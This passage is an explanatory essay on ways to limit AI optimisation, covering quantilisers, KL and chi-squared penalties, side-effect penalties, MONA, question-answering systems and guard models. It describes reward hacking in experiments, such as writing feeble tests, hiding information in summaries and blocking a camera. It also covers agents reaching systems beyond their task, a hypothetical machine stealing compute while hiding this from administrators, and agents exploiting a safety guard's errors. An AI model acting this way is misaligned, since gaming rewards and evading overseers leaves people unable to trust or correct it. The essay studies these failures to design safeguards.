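MIRI reports that Taylor found quantilisers do poorly in repeated games. Suppose a machine enters a digit every minute, and entering 7 three times in a row opens a dangerous valve. An operator who picks digits at random would open it in one of every 1,000 sets of three. If 7 has the highest score each time, a 0.1-quantiliser always enters it and the valve opens. Each decision raised the chance of entering 7 by no more than the permitted factor of ten, but the three together raised the chance of opening the valve by a factor of 1,000. This happens when harm depends on a combination of actions. If the harms of separate actions add up, the factor stays at ten.

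The designer could instead apply the quantiliser once to the whole sequence, which brings the chance of opening the valve back down to at most one in 100. The machine must then spread that factor of ten over all its actions. If it takes 1,000 actions, it could make each of them only about 0.2% more likely on average, which leaves little room to improve on what a person would have done.

More ambitious tasks need a smaller q. In Ashby's terms, a 0.01-quantiliser performs 6.6 bits of selection, enough to match the best of 100 ordinary attempts. A quantiliser set to find a plan that would turn up once in a billion ordinary attempts could also make a disaster a billion times more likely. So quantilisers suit tasks that an unusually good person could do, but offer little protection on unsolved problems, where people most want a machine's help.

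The guarantee also depends on what counts as ordinary. MIRI's answer to Armstrong's objection is that a quantiliser won't hand its task to a maximiser if doing so would be bizarre under the base distribution. That was a safer assumption in 2015, because a base distribution drawn from the records of today's programmers would include many who hand their work to AI agents. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* also covers quantilisers in its analysis of power-seeking, but the ceiling still applies to them. If ordinary behaviour leaves a machine running 10% of the time, a 0.5-quantiliser leaves it running at most 20% of the time, whatever its goal.

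Another weakness appears when ordinary actions have large effects in both directions. Suppose small delays on a railway cause about as many accidents as they prevent. The quantiliser's ceiling allows delays to cause ten times as many accidents, but nothing guarantees that they will also prevent ten times as many.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilisers on a car stuck between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game. The quantilisers learned to imitate only the best-scoring fraction of recorded human play. The robot's proxy reward was how far it leaned forward, and an agent trained to maximise this leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers earned more true reward than the maximising agent in all three tasks. The strictest quantiliser did substantially better than plain imitation with the robot, but quantilisers did somewhat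 worse than plain imitation in the other two tasks.

These results don't match the theory well. Carey showed that quantilisation gives the best guarantee when the proxy can't underrate an action by more than some fixed amount. Only the pinball game met this condition, and there the quantilisers did worse than imitation. If the proxy can both overrate and underrate actions without limit, imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

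In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind says it doesn't expect satisficers or quantilisers to be worth the loss in performance, because they restrict all of an agent's planning, harmless or not. This is a prediction rather than a measurement, but it comes from a company whose own agents would perform worse under these limits.

### Staying close to the original model

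Developers already limit the search with a KL penalty. Unlike a quantiliser, this penalty doesn't cap how many times more likely any single action can become, so it can fail when errors are heavy-tailed.

According to Wahi, a KL limit does guarantee a bound on how much the score's average error can rise. If M is the range of the score's errors, from the most underrated answer to the most overrated, then a model at divergence d has an average error at most M√(d/2) higher than the original model's. In the example with three answers, M is 0.52, so a developer would have to keep the divergence below 0.019 nats to guarantee that the average error rises by no more than 0.05. Even best-of-two has a divergence of about 0.13 nats, so a guarantee this strict would rule out nearly all useful selection.

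Distance from the original model is also a poor measure of danger. In one of Wahi's examples, a model gives three worthless answers equally often, and the scorer mistakenly rates the second highly. Raising the probability of the first answer to 70% moves the model 0.28 nats and reduces exploitation of the error. Raising the second from 33% to 40% moves it only 0.013 nats but increases exploitation. Limiting how far a model may move also can't protect against a scoring error that already affects much of its original output. In another example, half of a model's ordinary output is worthless but scores 0.90, and even a tightly limited form of optimisation reduced average true quality from 0.31 to 0.04.

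In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan proposed penalizing the chi-squared divergence (χ²) instead of KL divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithms of the factors by which outputs become more likely, while χ² averages the factors themselves and subtracts one. The policy that exploited heavy-tailed errors had a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats, but its χ² divergence is about 100 million.

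Their guarantee uses the correlation r between proxy and true reward under ordinary behaviour. With each reward measured in its own standard deviations,

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The formula comes from splitting a proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The chi-squared divergence limits how much the remainder can contribute to the gain. For the three answers, where r is 0.88, the formula guarantees an average quality of at least 0.83 at q = 0.5, about 0.80 at q = 0.1 and 0.37 at q = 0.02. The actual values were 0.88, 0.80 and 0.40, so the formula is a good warning of the collapse here.

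But the developer has to measure r, and a small sample of ordinary answers may not include the bad one. If the sample had only good and fair answers, score and quality would correlate perfectly, the term under the square root would be zero, and the formula would imply that more optimisation could only help.

Laidlaw and colleagues penalize differences in how often two policies reach each situation, as well as in what they do there. This matters for agents because one wrong command among thousands barely changes an agent's usual choice of commands, but may leave the agent working on a different company's server from then on. In four settings, including the training of a language model, their penalty prevented reward hacking better than the usual one.

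Both penalties compare a system with a model of ordinary behaviour, and that model can be wrong. Michael Cohen and colleagues examined this problem in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024). Suppose a network that imitates a person enters a situation that was not in its training data, and assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the person starting to repeat some simple pattern. Most of the penalty for a system that repeats the pattern comes at the beginning, because after a few repetitions the imitator assigns a high probability to more. The total divergence never exceeds log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, even after a million repetitions.

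Cohen and colleagues proved a formal version of this result and found some evidence for it when they fine-tuned a language model. The result suggests that KL penalties will protect people less as systems become more capable, because those systems will get into more situations where nobody has shown them what to do. Their proposed remedy, an imitator that rules out anything the person might not do, is still theoretical.

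### Softer selection in recent tests

Developers can also weaken selection without retraining a model. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and chooses one at random, with better odds for higher scores. Khalaf and colleagues proposed another method, best-of-Poisson, in which the number of answers drawn varies randomly around an average the developer sets. It comes provably close to the best trade-off between score and KL divergence, so developers can try many strengths of optimisation without training a new model for each.

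*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection on models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Without selection, the robot completed its task safely in 43.8% of attempts. Soft selection among 75 candidate actions raised that rate by eight or nine percentage points at the better settings, but very soft selection lost most of the gain. No single setting gave both the most safe completions and the fewest safety violations under every kind of scoring error. The paper calls the method a modest mitigation.

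Another approach is to adjust the scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from answers whose scores are uncertain, and tests this on mathematics and reasoning problems. The method works as long as the penalty is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. If the bad answer among the three lost 0.1 points for being rare, its score would drop from 0.64 to 0.54, below the good answer's 0.62, and no amount of selection would favour it. The same penalty would also lower the score of a rare but excellent answer, so a developer who uses the method gives up some of the unexpected good answers that make a strong search useful.

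### Charging for side effects

Designers can penalize large changes to the world instead of weakening the search. Alexander Turner and colleagues developed a way to do this, called attainable utility preservation, that doesn't require designers to list every change they don't want. Before each action, the machine estimates how well it could pursue some other goals, which can be chosen at random, if it acted and if it did nothing. It then loses points in proportion to the average difference between the two estimates.

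Suppose a warehouse robot can deliver a parcel by a quick route worth 10 points or a slow one worth 9. The quick route pushes a crate into a corner, where the robot can't get it out. This reduces the robot's chances of achieving three other goals from 80%, 60% and 70% to 0%, 60% and 10%, an average change of 0.47. The slow route changes them by 0.1 on average. If the designer subtracts 5 points per unit of average change, the quick route scores 7.7 and the slow one 8.5, so the robot takes the slow route and leaves the crate alone, even though it was given no rule about crates. If the penalty is 1 point per unit, it takes the quick route. If the penalty is 100 points, both routes score below zero and the robot stays where it is.

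The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. Taking over other people's computers would help a machine achieve almost any goal, so it would incur a large penalty. The method therefore directly addresses the argument about instrumental goals.

Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli tested it in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). Their agents worked on boards based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells live or die according to their neighbours and one change can spread. The agents had to build or remove certain patterns, and the researchers measured the damage to other patterns that weren't part of the task. Preserving their ability to pursue a single randomly generated goal was enough to let the agents finish their tasks and avoid many of the side effects, with only a modest increase in effort.

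The penalty has to be the right size for the stakes, as it did with the coffee robot's button. A more capable machine may also find ways to avoid the penalty. Armstrong pointed out in 2020 that it could build a powerful assistant and then handicap itself, so that its own abilities stayed about the same while the assistant changed the world. The method also penalizes good changes as well as bad ones. Curing a disease would change what is possible for millions of people, so a machine penalized for every such change would be poor at medicine. This limit suits a warehouse robot, whose job is to leave most things as they are, much better than a machine meant to make discoveries.

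### Rewarding one step at a time

A third kind of limit restricts how far ahead training rewards a system for planning. Many of the worst exploits take several steps, and the first step makes sense only because of a later reward. Suppose an AI writes the tests for a program and then the program itself, and its code passes thorough tests 60% of the time and feeble ones 95% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step for the final result, so the system learns to write feeble tests.

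In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), a training method that stops later results from affecting the reward for earlier steps. The reward for each step consists only of its immediate reward plus an overseer's rating of how useful the step will probably be. If the overseer rates thorough tests at 0.9 and weak ones at 0.3, the system learns to write thorough tests, even if weak ones would bring more success later. The system may still carry out long projects, but any foresight rewarded in training comes from the overseer.

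They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments:

- In the programming task, a language model wrote tests and then code to pass them.
- In a loan task, a language model first summarised an application and then decided on it, and could hide information in the summary that it wasn't supposed to use.
- In a small grid world, an agent earned a reward for each box it pushed into a hole, though the designers wanted only one. A camera ended the run when it saw a box go in, unless the agent had first blocked the view with another box.

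Ordinary training produced the exploit in each case, and MONA prevented it. The overseer didn't have to recognise the exploit, because MONA kept the later reward from reinforcing the step that set it up. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites the programming result as evidence that the method works on language-model agents.

This limit holds up better under repeated use than a quantiliser does, because the system gets no extra reward for setting up a trick early in a longer chain of actions. But MONA doesn't prevent exploits that fit into one step. A system that could fool the overseer about a single action would still be rewarded, and a more capable system would be better at fooling the overseer. MONA also doesn't remove plans that a model learned before this stage of training, for example from text written by people who plan.

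MONA reduces performance more when the overseer understands less. In the chess puzzle that begins with a knight sacrifice, an overseer who missed the checkmate would mark the first move as a blunder, and the system would learn not to play it. Ordinary training would reward the move because it wins. The method therefore gives up little performance on work that experts can judge as it goes along, and much more where the machine can foresee consequences that they miss. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also acknowledges that short-sighted training reduces performance.

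### Systems that answer but don't act

Designers can also restrict what a machine may do, which is often the simplest protection against a known exploit. Wahi observes that an agent with no access to the stored answers to a test can't copy them, however it was trained. The most thorough restriction is to build a system that only answers questions.

A system that only answers questions can still affect the world through its answers. Suppose it earns points for accurate predictions and someone asks whether a bank will fail. Predicting failure may start a run on the bank, which would make the prediction accurate. Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke suggested a remedy in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). In a small share of cases, chosen at random, a device hides the answer from everyone, and the system earns points only in those cases. It then has no reason to choose answers for their influence,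 because nobody reads the answers that earn points. This works for questions whose answers people can check later without having acted on them. It doesn't help with a request such as "design a better battery", where people have to build the battery to find out whether the design is good.

Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could have very powerful AI without building a single agent that pursues its own goals. They could use many separate services, each with a defined task and limited time and resources, including services that help develop others. Taking over computers would not improve a translation service's score, since the service finishes its task within seconds and is not scored on anything it could do later. On this view, Minsky's machine that turns the world into computers results from an unnecessary design choice.

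In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals to pursue in the world. One part would generate theories to explain what people have observed, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. Researchers could use it to understand a disease or choose an experiment. It could also estimate the chance that an ordinary agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the chance was too high.

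Suppose a guard of this kind allows only actions that it estimates have less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day could still have up to a 1% chance of causing harm each day, even if every estimate is right. The estimates will sometimes be wrong, and an agent that searches for actions the guard will allow will tend to find harmful ones whose risk the guard underestimates, just as it would exploit errors in any other score.

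The main objection to all these designs is that people want the machine to do the work. The writer Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that an agent saves its user the trouble of carrying out each suggestion, and can learn faster because it chooses what to try next. Suppose a job takes 60 steps, and a machine needs a minute for each. If a person then spends ten minutes reading and carrying out each suggestion, the job takes 11 hours instead of the one hour an agent would need. The restriction is also easy to remove, because a few lines of ordinary code can query a question-answering system for the next step, carry it out, return the result and repeat.

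Developers have largely behaved as Gwern expected, and the systems in the cheating tests and the Hugging Face incident were agents. This is consistent with Drexler's claim that useful AI doesn't require a single open-ended agent. A coding agent that stops when it has repaired a program is close to one of his services. But the agents in July also had a bounded task, and they used their tools and time to reach systems outside it. The bound therefore has to apply to what a system can reach as well as to what it is instructed to do.

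### Who pays for the limit

Whether developers keep a limit when they face competition depends partly on who is harmed by removing it. In the example with three answers, an unlimited search gives customers an average quality of 0.4, and a 0.5-quantiliser gives them 0.88. A developer who removed the limit would lose customers if those customers could judge quality. But customers who saw only the scores would choose the unlimited product, because its average score is 0.64 and the quantiliser's is 0.62.

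The machine with the conjecture is a harder case. Limited to renting computers, it has a 45% chance of finding the proof, while a rival that steals computing power has a 65% chance. The rival serves the customer better but harms strangers. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that constraining an AI's capabilities also limits the value it can produce, and they regard reducing risk without giving up capability as an open problem.

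Liability can make renting worth more to the machine's owner than stealing. Suppose the proof is worth $1,000 to the owner, renting costs $50 and the theft costs its victims $300. Without liability, stealing is worth $650 to the owner and renting $400. If the owner has to compensate the victims, stealing is worth only $350. But the owner will pay only if the victims find out who did it, and the machine's highest-scoring plan kept the administrators from noticing.
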